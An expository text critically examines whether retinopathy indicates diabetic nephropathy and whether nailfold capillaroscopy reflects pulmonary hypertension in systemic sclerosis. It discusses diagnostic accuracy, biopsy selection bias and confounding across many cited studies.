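High blood glucose injures capillaries in both the retina and the kidney. In the retina, it kills pericytes, the cells that wrap around capillaries and support their walls. The weakened walls bulge into microaneurysms and leak, and some capillaries close. Retinal tissue short of oxygen then releases vascular endothelial growth factor, a protein that makes vessels leakier and stimulates new ones to grow. Once these new vessels appear, doctors call the disease proliferative retinopathy.

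According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Renal Pathology*, the earliest change in the kidney is a thickening of the glomerular basement membrane, part of the filter between blood and urine. Pathologists can see this thickening with an electron microscope. Later the mesangium, the tissue that holds the capillary loops together, expands, and round Kimmelstiel–Wilson nodules form in it. Pathologists call this pattern diabetic nephropathy and grade it from class I (thickened membrane only) through class II (expanded mesangium) and class III (nodules) to class IV (advanced scarring). They grade by eye, so two pathologists may classify the same tissue differently, which means the reference standard itself has some error.

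A patient with type 2 diabetes and protein in the urine may have diabetic nephropathy or an unrelated condition, such as an immune disease of the glomeruli that needs immunosuppressive drugs. Biopsy can distinguish them, but Espinel, Agraz and colleagues (2015), in *Renal Biopsy in Type 2 Diabetic Patients*, note that most diabetic patients with kidney involvement never have one. Doctors therefore look at the retina. Retinopathy shows that diabetes has already damaged small vessels in the eye, which makes diabetes a more likely cause of the kidney disease, while a retina without this damage raises the suspicion of another cause. In most of the studies below, every patient has kidney disease, and the hidden state to be inferred from the retina is its cause.

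### How often the retina and the biopsy agree

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between diabetic retinopathy and diabetic nephropathy in type 2 diabetes*, studied 272 patients who had a kidney biopsy at a Beijing hospital between 2016 and 2020. Two ophthalmologists graded the retinas from photographs or dye images, and two pathologists read the biopsies. Of the 140 patients with diabetic nephropathy, 121 had retinopathy, a sensitivity of 86 per cent. Of the 132 with other kidney diseases, 104 did not have retinopathy, a specificity of 79 per cent.

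Proliferative retinopathy was much rarer but was stronger evidence of diabetic nephropathy. Of the 39 patients in the sample who had it, 37 (95 per cent) had diabetic nephropathy and two had other diseases. Its sensitivity was 26 per cent and its specificity 98.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues put the probability of diabetic nephropathy in a patient with proliferative retinopathy at 61.4 per cent rather than 95, but 61.4 per cent is the test's overall accuracy.

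Pooled results are less favourable. Li, Su and colleagues (2021), in *The predictive value of diabetic retinopathy on subsequent diabetic nephropathy*, combined ten prospective studies with 635 patients and found that retinopathy had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.77 for nephropathy confirmed by kidney biopsy. The analysis sorted patients by whether retinopathy and nephropathy were present. It is therefore evidence for a diagnostic claim and does not show who will develop nephropathy in future, although the title suggests it does.

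The ten studies' results also vary widely. In an Italian study, all 14 patients with diabetic nephropathy had retinopathy, while in a Spanish one only 9 of 26 did. Specificity ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. In the five studies with a mean age below 50, the odds of diabetic nephropathy were 11 times as high in patients with retinopathy as in those without it, but in the four with a higher mean age they were only 1.2 times as high. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that age was the reason.

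Li and colleagues excluded retrospective studies because they suspected that these had biased an earlier meta-analysis of 26 biopsy studies. Their results barely differed from the earlier sensitivity of 0.65 and specificity of 0.75. *Diagnostic Performance of Retinopathy in the Detection of Diabetic Nephropathy* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 45 studies with 4,561 patients and found a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.78. The three analyses draw on overlapping literature, so their similar results are not independent, but they do make it likely that the Beijing sensitivity of 86 per cent is unusually high.

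### Predictive values for 1,000 patients

The share of correct results depends on how common the disease is, as in the earlier comparison of a kidney clinic with an optician's. The table applies Li and colleagues' pooled sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease.

| | 20% have diabetic nephropathy | 60% have diabetic nephropathy |
|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, diabetic nephropathy | 128 | 384 |
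| Retinopathy, other kidney disease | 184 | 92 |
| Clean retina, diabetic nephropathy | 72 | 216 |
| Clean retina, other kidney disease | 616 | 308 |
| Positive predictive value | 128/312 = 41% | 384/476 = 81% |
| Negative predictive value | 616/688 = 90% | 308/524 = 59% |

At 20 per cent prevalence, most patients with retinopathy have some other kidney disease, but a clean retina is fairly reassuring evidence against diabetic nephropathy. At 60 per cent, most patients with retinopathy have diabetic nephropathy, but so do 41 per cent of patients with clean retinas. The retinal evidence is equally strong in both cases. Retinopathy multiplies the odds of diabetic nephropathy by 0.64/0.23, or about 2.8, and a clean retina multiplies them by 0.36/0.77, or about 0.47.

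Real clinics fall in both columns. Pieczaba, Bielenin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Model Predicting Presence of Diabetic Nephropathy in Renal Biopsy*, cite biopsy series in which the share of diabetic nephropathy ranges from 6.5 to 94 per cent. A doctor who skips the biopsy and diagnoses diabetic nephropathy whenever retinopathy is present will be wrong in no more than one case in ten only if diabetic nephropathy accounts for at least about 76 per cent of kidney disease in that clinic.

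### Who gets a biopsy

These calculations assume that the sensitivity and specificity measured in biopsied patients also apply to everyone else. That is doubtful because a clean retina is a common reason for biopsy. Janković, Dimković and colleagues (2023), in *Presence of Non-Diabetic Kidney Diseases in Biopsy Specimens of Diabetic Patients*, also list blood in the urine, heavy protein loss and a rapid decline in kidney function as reasons, and add that criteria differ even between individual doctors.

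For example, suppose that among 1,000 patients, 600 have diabetic nephropathy and 400 have other kidney diseases. Retinopathy is present in 480 of the first group and 120 of the second, so as a sign of diabetic nephropathy it has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.70. Doctors then biopsy everyone without retinopathy but only a randomly chosen quarter of those with it. Among the biopsied patients with diabetic nephropathy, 120 have retinopathy and 120 do not, so the measured sensitivity falls to 0.50. Among those with other diseases, 30 have retinopathy and 280 do not, so the measured specificity rises to 0.90.

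This selection does not change the predictive values if doctors choose at random among patients with the same retinal finding. In that case, 120 of the 150 biopsied patients with retinopathy have diabetic nephropathy, the same 80 per cent as in the whole group. In practice, doctors are more likely to biopsy a patient with retinopathy when something else points to a different disease, such as blood in the urine or a sudden decline in kidney function. Diabetic nephropathy is then rarer among the biopsied patients with retinopathy than among all patients with retinopathy, so the predictive value comes out too low.

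The earlier meta-analysis of 26 studies included five prospective studies that biopsied consecutive patients with protein in the urine. Their pooled sensitivity was 0.70 and their specificity 0.73. For four others, which selected patients by features such as absent retinopathy or blood in the urine, the figures were 0.50 and 0.77. Both differences are in the direction the example predicts, although the difference in specificity is small enough to be due to chance.

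In a more extreme case, Pieczaba and colleagues analysed 115 patients with diabetes who had biopsies in Wrocław between 2010 and 2024, mainly because their kidney disease was atypical. Retinopathy was present in 14 of the 50 patients with diabetic nephropathy and one of the 65 with other diseases, which gives a sensitivity of 28 per cent and a specificity of 98.5 per cent. The patients with diabetic nephropathy in Wrocław and Beijing had had diabetes for a similar time (about 14 and 13 years) and had similar levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so more severe kidney disease probably doesn't explain Beijing's sensitivity of 86 per cent. Different reasons for biopsy and different eye examinations are more likely explanations. The Wrocław doctors used ophthalmoscopy, a direct look into the eye, which can miss small lesions that photographs would show.

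The Wrocław researchers combined retinopathy with younger age and the need for insulin in a model to predict biopsy results. Among patients of the same age and insulin need, those with retinopathy had 18 times the odds of diabetic nephropathy, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 152 because only one patient with another disease had retinopathy. The odds ratio from the raw counts is about 25, and one more such patient would have halved it. The pathologists also knew the patients' clinical details, which may have influenced borderline diagnoses, and the researchers did not test the model on new patients. The model is therefore stronger evidence that retinopathy helps predict diabetic nephropathy than it is for the size of the effect.

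### Severe cases and missing middles

A test usually looks more accurate when researchers compare people who clearly have a disease with people who clearly don't. In *Diabetic retinopathy may predict the renal outcomes of patients with diabetic nephropathy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) give figures that show how much this could matter. They studied 250 patients in Chengdu whose biopsies showed diabetic nephropathy and no other kidney disease. Only 48 per cent had retinopathy, partly because its absence was one of the hospital's reasons for doing a biopsy. Retinopathy was present in 12.5 per cent of patients in class I, 28 per cent in early class II, 57 per cent in late class II, 61 per cent in class III and 42 per cent in class IV. A study that recruited only patients in late class II and class III would find a sensitivity of 60 per cent, while one that recruited only patients in class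 I and early class II would find 24 per cent.

The Beijing study had no class I patients. Its comparison group may also have made the test look more accurate than it is. The patients with other kidney diseases had had diabetes for a median of four years, against 13 for those with diabetic nephropathy, and retinopathy takes years to develop. If both groups had had diabetes for 13 years, more of the comparison patients would probably have had retinopathy, and the specificity would have been lower.

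Wang and colleagues also excluded patients who had both diabetic nephropathy and another kidney disease. Such patients are common. Janković and colleagues found both in 11 of 74 biopsied patients in Belgrade, and Espinel and colleagues put the share at about a third. A simple rule based on the retina is also most likely to fail in these patients, because a doctor who sees retinopathy may stop looking for the second, treatable disease. In Belgrade, however, none of the seven mixed cases with available retinal findings had retinopathy, so the rule would have missed their diabetic nephropathy instead. Among patients with diabetic nephropathy alone, 11 of 20 had retinopathy, a sensitivity of 55 per cent, which falls to 41 per cent if the mixed cases count as diabetic nephropathy.

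Fitzgerald, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance of diabetic retinopathy severity in a cohort of diabetic nephropathy patients*, asked instead whether severe eye disease accompanies severe kidney disease. They compared 164 people in New Mexico who had type 2 diabetes and kidney failure with 165 who had mild kidney disease and a nearly normal filtration rate. They had no biopsies, so they assessed the kidneys from dialysis records and a filtration rate calculated from creatinine. Of the people with kidney failure, 65 per cent had proliferative retinopathy, but 18 per cent had only mild retinopathy or none. Of those with mild kidney disease, 39 per cent had proliferative retinopathy.

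As a test for kidney failure, proliferative retinopathy had a sensitivity of 79 per cent and a specificity of 51 per cent. Both figures leave out everyone whose retinopathy was between mild and proliferative. If these patients count as not having proliferative retinopathy, the sensitivity is 65 per cent and the specificity 61 per cent. Both results are poor, since dialysis patients should be easy to distinguish from people with nearly normal kidneys.

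Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers found their patients. They searched hospital records for diagnoses of eye disease as well as kidney disease, which would bring in people with advanced retinopathy and healthy kidneys. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 7 per cent for proliferative retinopathy among people with diabetes in general, far below the 39 per cent in the New Mexico group with mild kidney disease. Fitzgerald and colleagues also report that proliferative retinopathy was no longer associated with kidney failure once they adjusted for creatinine and HbA1c. This is weak evidence of discordance, because the filtration rate that separates the two groups is calculated from creatinine, so adjusting for creatinine removes most of the difference that retinopathy was supposed to detect.

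### Why the eye and the kidney disagree

Some apparent disagreement between retina and kidney comes from misdiagnosing the kidney disease. The New Mexico patients with kidney failure and nearly clean retinas may have had a kidney disease that diabetes did not cause, but nobody can tell without a biopsy. *Renal structure in type 2 diabetes* describes biopsies done for research, where the choice of patients depends less on a doctor's suspicion. Only 30 per cent of patients with slightly raised albumin in the urine, and 50 per cent of those with heavier protein loss, had the typical diabetic pattern. Others had nearly normal kidneys, or scarring mainly in the vessels and tubules that might come from ageing or high blood pressure.

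In Chengdu, 130 patients had biopsy-proven diabetic nephropathy but no retinopathy. Misdiagnosis of the kidney disease cannot explain these cases, but doctors may have missed early retinal damage in some of them. *Multimodal Retinal Imaging for Systemic Microvascular Phenotyping* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews OCT angiography studies that found sparser retinal capillaries in people with diabetes and reduced kidney function, including some with no visible retinopathy.

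The two organs may also respond differently to the same glucose exposure. Besides the difference between sealed and porous capillaries, Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a tough capsule limits swelling in the kidney, whereas the retina can thicken freely. They also cite a mouse study in which the cells lining the two organs' capillaries differed in gene activity before diabetes began and then reacted differently to high glucose. Different aspects of glucose exposure may also harm each organ. Li and colleagues cite a study in which long-term swings in blood glucose predicted nephropathy but had no effect on the progression of retinopathy.

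Fitzgerald and colleagues favour inherited differences as the explanation. Researchers have linked particular gene variants to each complication, so a person could inherit protection for the eye but not for the kidney. But the New Mexico study collected no genetic data, and its results would look the same if local responses or timing were responsible. A genetic study of retinopathy and nephropathy, discussed in a later section, gives more direct evidence.

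The retina and kidney could disagree because diabetes damages one before the other. In type 1 diabetes, retinopathy usually appears before nephropathy, and nephropathy without retinopathy is uncommon. The order is less regular in type 2 diabetes. If the retina showed damage five years before the kidney in every patient, a study that examined each person once would still find many with only retinopathy. Distinguishing delayed kidney damage from lasting protection requires examining the same people repeatedly.

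### What agreement with a biopsy can establish

When retinopathy and biopsy agree, the retina is useful evidence about the cause of kidney disease in patients like those studied, but the agreement does not show that a retinal photograph adds to what the doctor already knows. In the Beijing study, retinopathy may partly have separated people with 13 years of diabetes from people with four, which a doctor can learn by asking. In the Wrocław study, retinopathy remained a strong predictor after adjustment for age and insulin, but the final model did not include the duration of diabetes. A better test of whether the photograph adds information would compare patients who have had diabetes for the same length of time.

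Retinopathy can agree with a biopsy about the cause of kidney disease without reflecting every part of the kidney. Among the Beijing patients with diabetic nephropathy, Kimmelstiel–Wilson nodules were present in 42 per cent of those without retinopathy, 70 per cent of those with nonproliferative retinopathy and 95 per cent of those with proliferative retinopathy. But the severity of retinopathy was not significantly related to damage in the kidney's small arteries. Zhang and colleagues also found no link between retinopathy and thickened arteriole walls in the kidney. The closest match was with changes in the mesangium, which does not fit well with the idea that the retina shows the condition of blood vessels elsewhere. Gu and colleagues conclude that retinal measurements cannot stand in for kidney pathology.

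Software that analyses the whole retinal photograph may extract more information than a retinopathy grade contains. Meng, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a deep-learning system called DeepDKD to distinguish diabetic nephropathy from other kidney disease in people with diabetes. Its AUC was 0.91 in the internal test and between 0.73 and 0.84 in 244 people from other datasets in China, Malaysia and Britain. Jiang and colleagues' pooled AUC for retinopathy alone was 0.79, so it is not yet clear whether DeepDKD performs better than an ordinary eye examination.

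Zhang and colleagues also followed 141 of their patients to see whether retinopathy predicted kidney failure, which 59 of them developed. Patients with retinopathy progressed to kidney failure at about 2.6 times the rate of those without, after adjustment for kidney function, diabetes duration and the biopsy findings. The size of the effect is uncertain (confidence interval 1.2 to 5.5), but the result suggests that the retina carries some information about prognosis that a single kidney biopsy does not. However, the eye and kidney did not improve together under treatment in a trial of enalapril and losartan.

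## One disease in two places: nailfold capillaries in systemic sclerosis

In diabetes, the eye and the kidney are exposed to the same glucose but respond to it differently. Systemic sclerosis is a more favourable test of whether one set of vessels can show the state of another, because the disease attacks small vessels in many organs and at the base of the fingernail. This rare disease also scars the skin and internal organs. Almost every patient has Raynaud's phenomenon, in which the fingers turn white or blue in the cold.

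About 10 to 15 per cent of patients with systemic sclerosis develop pulmonary arterial hypertension (PAH). The walls of the small arteries in the lung thicken, the pressure in the pulmonary artery rises, and eventually the right side of the heart can fail. Many more patients have interstitial lung disease, which scars the lung tissue itself. Doctors often find PAH late. *Nailfold Capillaroscopy in Systemic Sclerosis Patients with and without Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension* (Minopoulou, Theodorakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) cites registries in which up to 75 per cent of patients already had marked symptoms at diagnosis. Doctors would benefit from a simple examination that helped them choose whom to catheterise. Examining the nailfold is an obvious candidate, although the finger loses capillaries while the lung's arteries narrow.

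### Early, active and late patterns

Doctors sort the nailfold changes of systemic sclerosis into three patterns. In the early pattern, a few capillaries have swollen into giant loops and a few have bled, but the total number of capillaries is nearly normal. In the active pattern, giant loops and bleeds are frequent and capillaries have begun to disappear. In the late pattern, the giant loops have mostly gone, large areas have no capillaries, and many of the remaining capillaries are branched or bushy.

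The table adds average densities from *Nailfold capillaroscopy in SSc* (Vanhaecke, Cutolo and colleagues, 2022), a study of 334 patients at seven European centres. The frequencies come from *Prevalence, distribution and associations of the scleroderma capillaroscopic patterns* (De Angelis, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of an Italian registry of 1,689 patients.

| | Early | Active | Late |
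|---|---|---|---|
| Giant capillaries | few | frequent | few or none |
| Microhaemorrhages | few | frequent | none |
| Capillary loss | not obvious | moderate | severe |
| Mean capillaries per mm | 6.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Share of patients ill for 5 years or less | 30% | 52% | 13% |
| Share of patients ill for more than 10 years | 15% | 44% | 36% |

These patterns are best established for distinguishing Raynaud's phenomenon that occurs by itself from Raynaud's due to systemic sclerosis. Since 2013, the American and European classification criteria for systemic sclerosis have included nailfold changes, so these changes agree with the diagnosis partly by definition, though any agreement with lung disease is not circular in this way.

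Different groups may classify the same nailfold differently. Vanhaecke and colleagues found the late pattern in 6 per cent of their patients, whose median disease duration was five years. That is less than half the share among the Italian patients who had been ill for five years or less. They also found at least one microhaemorrhage in 8 of their 19 patients with the late pattern, although the usual definition excludes them.

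Software could make the readings more consistent. For *CAPI-Detect* (2025), three or four observers read each of 1,780 recordings, and the researchers trained their program only on recordings where at most one observer disagreed. *Deep Learning Performance in Analyzing Nailfold Videocapillaroscopy Images in Systemic Sclerosis* (2025) began with 1,280 images from 50 patients and 30 healthy people, but the researchers removed 303 as unclassifiable or of poor quality. Removing difficult images makes a program look more accurate than it would be in a clinic. In *Nailfold capillaroscopy in patients with systemic sclerosis-associated interstitial lung disease*, Smith, Denton and colleagues (2025) had baseline images from 99 patients in a drug trial and could not use about a third of them. The programs in the first two studies also use a doctor's reading of the image as the reference standard, so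 they can make the readings more reliable but provide no new evidence about the lung.

### Comparisons with right heart catheterisation

*Significant nailfold capillary loss and late capillaroscopic pattern* (De Angelis, Riccieri and colleagues, 2024) compared 55 patients with catheter-confirmed PAH and 55 patients with systemic sclerosis who probably did not have PAH. In the PAH group, 36.4 per cent had fewer than four capillaries per millimetre, compared with 9.1 per cent of the other group. The late pattern was present in 54.5 per cent of the PAH group and 7.3 per cent of the other group, so as a sign of PAH it had a sensitivity of 55 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent.

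After adjustment for age, disease duration, antibodies, treatment and other factors, the odds ratio for very low density was 38, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 368. The interval is so wide because only one patient with PAH was in the comparison group, which was people with more than nine capillaries per millimetre. One more such patient would have halved the unadjusted odds ratio of 28. Comparing very low density with all higher densities gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 5.7, which is a more stable summary of the same data.

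For ethical reasons, the researchers did not catheterise the comparison group. Instead, they selected patients with a low probability of PAH according to DETECT, a screening score based on blood tests, lung function, an electrocardiogram and heart ultrasound. This selection left out patients who had a worrying score but normal lung pressure. Their absence, like that of the middle cases in kidney research, probably makes nailfold imaging look more accurate than it is.

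The researchers also added the nailfold findings to a model based on clinical information, which raised its AUC from 0.87 to 0.99. An AUC so close to perfect, from 110 patients and more than a dozen predictors, suggests overfitting, where a model partly fits peculiarities of its own sample. The clinical model also included drugs that doctors prescribe for PAH, so some of its accuracy came from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The gain needs confirmation in new patients.

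A catheter also measures how high the pressure is, which allows a stricter test within the PAH group. *Peripheral Microangiopathy Changes in Pulmonary Arterial Hypertension Related to Systemic Sclerosis* (Giuggioli, Riccieri and colleagues, 2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.35 between capillary density score and mean pulmonary artery pressure in 35 patients. The researchers scored density from 0 (more than nine capillaries per millimetre) to 3 (fewer than four), so the positive correlation means that patients with fewer capillaries tended to have higher pressure, as expected. Density scores account for about 12 per cent (0.35 squared) of the variation in the patients' pressure ranks.

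Even this modest result is fragile. Giuggioli and colleagues calculated 40 correlations between nailfold features and measurements of the heart and lungs. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, the number expected by chance if there were no real correlations. Both were between capillary density and pulmonary pressure, measured once by catheter and once by ultrasound, so they are nearly one result. Only four patients had seven or more capillaries per millimetre. Their median pressure was 29 mmHg, compared with 38 in the rest. Density correlated only weakly (0.14) with resistance, which reflects the state of the lung's vessels more directly than pressure does.

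In the larger study of 55 patients with PAH, density score and areas without capillaries each had a correlation of 0.34 with pressure. The smaller study had found a similar correlation for density score, but 0.03 for areas without capillaries. The two studies share several authors and hospitals and may share patients, so the larger one is not an independent replication.

Minopoulou and colleagues pooled seven earlier studies with 101 PAH patients and 277 others. In the studies that confirmed PAH by catheter, patients with PAH had on average 1.2 fewer capillaries per millimetre (confidence interval 0.1 to 2.3). The odds of an active or late pattern were 7.3 times as high with PAH (3.0 to 18.0). The density results varied widely between studies, while the pattern results were fairly consistent. There is good evidence that the groups differ, but weak evidence that the nailfold tracks the severity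 of lung disease.

### Predicting later organ damage

*Nailfold capillaroscopy for prediction of novel future severe organ involvement in systemic sclerosis* (2013) followed 66 Belgian and 82 Italian patients for 18 to 24 months. The researchers recorded new severe disease in any of nine organ systems and adjusted for disease duration, type of skin disease and vessel-widening drugs. The odds of new severe disease were 26.7 times as high with the late pattern as with a normal nailfold in the Belgian cohort, and 6.7 times as high in the Italian cohort.

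These figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumption that the patterns are equally spaced steps from normal to late, so that each step multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the Belgian cohort the factor was 2.99, and cubing it for three steps gives about 26.7. That number was not estimated from the patients with late patterns alone. The confidence interval for one Belgian step was 1.3 to 8.8, which widens to roughly 2 to 690 over three steps. Both cohorts support a trend towards more organ damage with worse patterns, but neither gives a usable estimate of the risk for a patient with the late pattern.

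Vanhaecke and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale, with one blinded reader for all the images. Over two years, 77 per cent of their 334 patients developed new or worse organ disease. The odds of this were 2.14 times as high in patients with a severe (active or late) pattern as in the others (confidence interval 1.33 to 3.48). Because the outcome was so common, the difference in risk is smaller than the odds ratio suggests. About 83 per cent of patients with a severe pattern had the outcome, compared with 69 per cent of the others.

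The published odds ratio for "normal" capillary density is 0.77 (interval 0.66 to 0.89). This interval is too narrow for a comparison of two groups within 334 patients, so the ratio almost certainly applies to each additional capillary per millimetre. Three more capillaries per millimetre would then reduce the odds by more than half.

Most of the predicted damage was near the nailfold. Skin disease worsened in 140 patients, and 111 developed new ulcers, pitted scars or gangrene, the study's measure of damage to vessels in the extremities. Capillary density and pattern predicted some of these outcomes. The results for the lung were inconclusive. Only five patients developed catheter-confirmed PAH, and the interval for a severe pattern ran from 0.4 to 59, which is compatible with almost any effect.

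Unexpectedly, patients with microhaemorrhages were less likely to develop new pulmonary hypertension, defined here by an ultrasound estimate of pressure (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.23 to 0.93). But Vanhaecke and colleagues had run 72 tests before adjustment, six combinations of nailfold features for each of twelve outcomes. Three or four should reach significance by chance alone, and six did. The microhaemorrhage result had a p-value of 0.008, whereas a strict correction for 72 tests would require about 0.0007.

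Chance may not fully explain this, since other studies had similar results. De Angelis and colleagues found frequent microhaemorrhages in 20 per cent of their patients with PAH and 36 per cent of those without. Capillary loss cannot explain much of the result in the European study. Bleeding might be a sign that the disease has not yet destroyed the capillaries, but only 11 of the 137 patients without microhaemorrhages had the late pattern, and 61 had no scleroderma pattern at all.

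Microhaemorrhages were also associated with lower risk in a cardiovascular study. Valera-Ribera, Alegre-Sancho and colleagues followed 276 patients for a median of 9.5 years, during which 45 had a major cardiovascular event. They first presented the work as *Nailfold Capillaroscopy Improves Cardiovascular Risk Stratification in Systemic Sclerosis* (2025). The late pattern was associated with about four times the rate of events. Adding nailfold findings to SCORE2, a European risk calculator based on age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.78. The researchers tested this improvement by resampling the same patients, so it may be smaller in new ones.

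This is evidence that the nailfold adds information beyond the general causes of heart disease. But SCORE2 includes no measure of systemic sclerosis, so another measure of the disease's severity might have improved it just as much. Heart attacks and similar events also don't reveal the state of the heart's small vessels. The review *Mitochondrial Dysregulation and Molecular Signaling in Systemic Sclerosis Cardiac Disease* (2026) notes that few researchers have examined whether the nailfold is informative about those vessels or whether damage in the two places merely develops in parallel.

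### Disease duration as a shared cause

Patients who have been ill longer have had more time to lose capillaries in the finger and to develop PAH, which usually appears 10 to 15 years after the disease begins. Duration alone could therefore produce a correlation between nailfold and lung damage. De Angelis and colleagues meant to match their two groups for duration, but the patients with PAH had been ill an average of 17.6 years and the others 13.8. Minopoulou and colleagues found a similar gap of three years across the studies they reviewed.

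Data from the Italian registry suggest that disease duration is unlikely to account for most of the gap in the late pattern between patients with and without PAH. If every patient with PAH had been ill for more than ten years, every patient without it for five years or less, and PAH had no other connection with the nailfold, the late pattern would be present in 36.0 per cent of patients with PAH and 13.2 per cent of those without it, an odds ratio of 3.7. In the comparison of 55 patients with PAH and 55 without, the actual figures were 54.5 and 7.3 per cent, an odds ratio of 15, although the two groups had far more similar durations. Differences in how doctors read the images make this estimate rough.

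Disease duration also correlated only weakly with pulmonary pressure (0.13) in *Systemic sclerosis in Egyptian population with emphasis on clinical and nailfold capillaroscopic features*, a study of 222 patients. If duration were the only link and the relationships were linear, the correlation between nailfold changes and pulmonary pressure could not exceed 0.13. But patients may misremember when their symptoms began, which would make duration's influence look weaker than it is.

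In the registry, 10.9 per cent of patients ill for two years or less already had the late pattern of capillary loss, and they were more likely to have had renal crisis, a sudden and dangerous form of kidney damage. The remaining shared cause is probably the intensity of the disease, which varies between patients who have been ill for the same length of time.

### Useful for risk without measuring the lung

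A shared cause is specific if little else changes the readout in the same way, and general if many common conditions do. Systemic sclerosis, also called scleroderma, is a specific cause of the scleroderma patterns. In *Primary pulmonary hypertension is not associated with scleroderma-like changes in nailfold capillaries* (2001), blinded graders found such changes in 9 of 15 patients with scleroderma and 1 of 37 with pulmonary hypertension of unknown cause. The changes were about 22 times as frequent in the scleroderma group. A doctor who sees them in a patient with unexplained pulmonary hypertension has good reason to suspect systemic sclerosis.

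Nailfold capillaries are a much less certain guide to PAH than to systemic sclerosis, because most patients with the disease never develop PAH. Take 1,000 patients with systemic sclerosis, 100 of whom have PAH. If the late pattern is present in 55 per cent of those with PAH and in 26 per cent of all patients, as in the Italian registry, then 257 patients have the pattern and 55 of them have PAH. The risk of PAH is 21 per cent with the late pattern and 6 per cent without it. That difference could help a doctor decide whom to catheterise, although 79 per cent of the patients with the late pattern would not have PAH. In De Angelis and colleagues' low-risk comparison group, only 7 per cent had the late pattern. Using that frequency for all patients without PAH would raise the calculated risk to 45 per cent, so comparing against low-risk patients can greatly distort a prediction.

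Nailfold capillaries would count as a measurement of the lung only if they could distinguish between two patients with equally severe systemic sclerosis, only one of whom has diseased lung arteries. De Angelis and colleagues came closest to testing this when they adjusted for antibodies, skin disease and finger ulcers. But these are imperfect measures of severity, so the association that remained may reflect severity and not the state of the lung.

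The distinction matters less for risk prediction. A readout that reflects a specific shared cause can be useful if doctors have no better way to assess that cause. They can already measure blood pressure with a cuff and glucose with a blood test, but no comparably simple test shows how badly systemic sclerosis has damaged a patient's small vessels. In *The clinical profile of systemic sclerosis without a 'scleroderma pattern' at nailfold capillaroscopy*, Tonutti, De Santis and colleagues (2026) studied the 90 patients in the Italian registry who had no scleroderma pattern. Their lungs transferred gas into the blood about as well as other patients' lungs at the start, but better one, two and five years later. The nailfold carried information about the course of the disease that this lung test did not yet show.

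Evidence is mixed on whether nailfold and lung disease progress together. Smith and colleagues and De Angelis and colleagues both cite a three-year study in which patients who progressively lost capillaries were more likely to develop PAH, but no more likely to have worsening interstitial lung disease. This fits a process that affects vessels in both places. In the drug trial that Smith and colleagues drew on, nintedanib slowed lung scarring, but nailfold measurements barely changed over a year on either the drug or placebo. Only 76 patients supplied usable images, and a year may be too short for capillaries to change, so the trial is weak evidence that nailfold and lung disease progress independently.

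### Pulmonary hypertension without sclerosis

If the nailfold reflected pressure in the lung, it should look similar whatever raised the pressure. *Peripheral microangiopathy in precapillary pulmonary hypertension* (Arvanitaki, Giannakoulas and colleagues, 2021) examined 14 patients with idiopathic PAH, which has no known cause, and 14 whose pulmonary hypertension came from old blood clots. The two groups had 8.4 and 8.0 capillaries per millimetre, compared with 9.7 in 30 healthy people. None of the patients had a scleroderma pattern. In the idiopathic group, no nailfold feature correlated with any measurement of pressure, flow or heart function, although a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate correlation.

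The patients with idiopathic PAH had a mean pulmonary pressure of 44 mmHg and a capillary density within the normal range. De Angelis and colleagues' patients with systemic sclerosis and PAH had a lower mean pressure, 39 mmHg, yet 51 of the 55 had six or fewer capillaries per millimetre. So did 35 of the 55 patients with systemic sclerosis who probably had no PAH. A doctor who inferred lung pressure from nailfold capillary density would rank these groups in the wrong order.

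Still, people with pulmonary hypertension but no sclerosis seem to have slightly fewer capillaries than healthy people. In Arvanitaki and colleagues' study they were also heavier, which may explain part of the difference. *PAH clinical worsening associated with fewer fingernail capillaries*, by Maia, reports a Dutch study that found the same loss in 30 patients with idiopathic or inherited PAH. The risk that the disease would worsen doubled with each missing capillary per millimetre, though only 11 patients got worse. The researchers also re-examined seven patients with clot-related disease after procedures to reopen their lung arteries. Pressure returned to normal in most patients who had such a procedure, but capillary density in these seven had not changed after a median of 3.3 years. High lung pressure therefore probably doesn't keep the capillaries sparse, unless lost capillaries cannot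 grow back. The researchers suggest that a common mechanism damages vessels in both the lung and the finger.

### Diabetes and high blood pressure

Diabetes changes the nailfold too, but in ways that are common in healthy people. *Non-invasive detection of early microvascular changes in juveniles with type 1 diabetes* reported abnormal capillary shapes in 69 per cent of 86 children with diabetes and 46 per cent of 35 children without it. These shapes were therefore 1.5 times as common in diabetes, compared with 22 times for scleroderma-type changes in the 2001 study. Finding them hardly changes the probability that a child has diabetes, which a blood test can determine anyway.

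Evidence that the nailfold reflects diabetic damage elsewhere is inconsistent. *Computerized nailfold video‐capillaroscopy in type 2 diabetes* examined 102 outpatients and did not find significantly more nailfold changes in those with retinopathy or impaired kidneys. It cites other studies that did find more abnormal capillaries in people with retinopathy. In *Nailfold capillaroscopy in diabetic retinopathy*, Zhou and Cen (2026) reviewed evidence from cross-sectional studies. These studies examine each person once, so they cannot show whether nailfold changes come before damage to the eye.

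Sparse capillaries are even less specific. In their earlier protocol, Arvanitaki and colleagues cite research that found too few skin capillaries in people with high blood pressure and in young people on dialysis. A low capillary count alone could therefore reflect hypertension, kidney disease, pulmonary hypertension or systemic sclerosis. Giant capillaries beside areas with no capillaries narrow the possibilities much further, so nailfold microscopy is more informative in a scleroderma clinic than in a diabetes clinic.

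## How much retinal prediction owes to age, sex and blood pressure

Most people who have a heart attack or a stroke don't have a disease like systemic sclerosis that marks their small vessels in an unusual way. Their risk comes mainly from common factors such as age, male sex and high blood pressure, and a retinal photograph contains information about all of these. A program that analyses photographs can therefore predict heart attacks even if it detects nothing beyond age, sex and blood pressure. To find out whether it detects more, researchers have to measure its added value, which is how much it improves a model that already includes the known factors affecting both the retina and heart attack risk.

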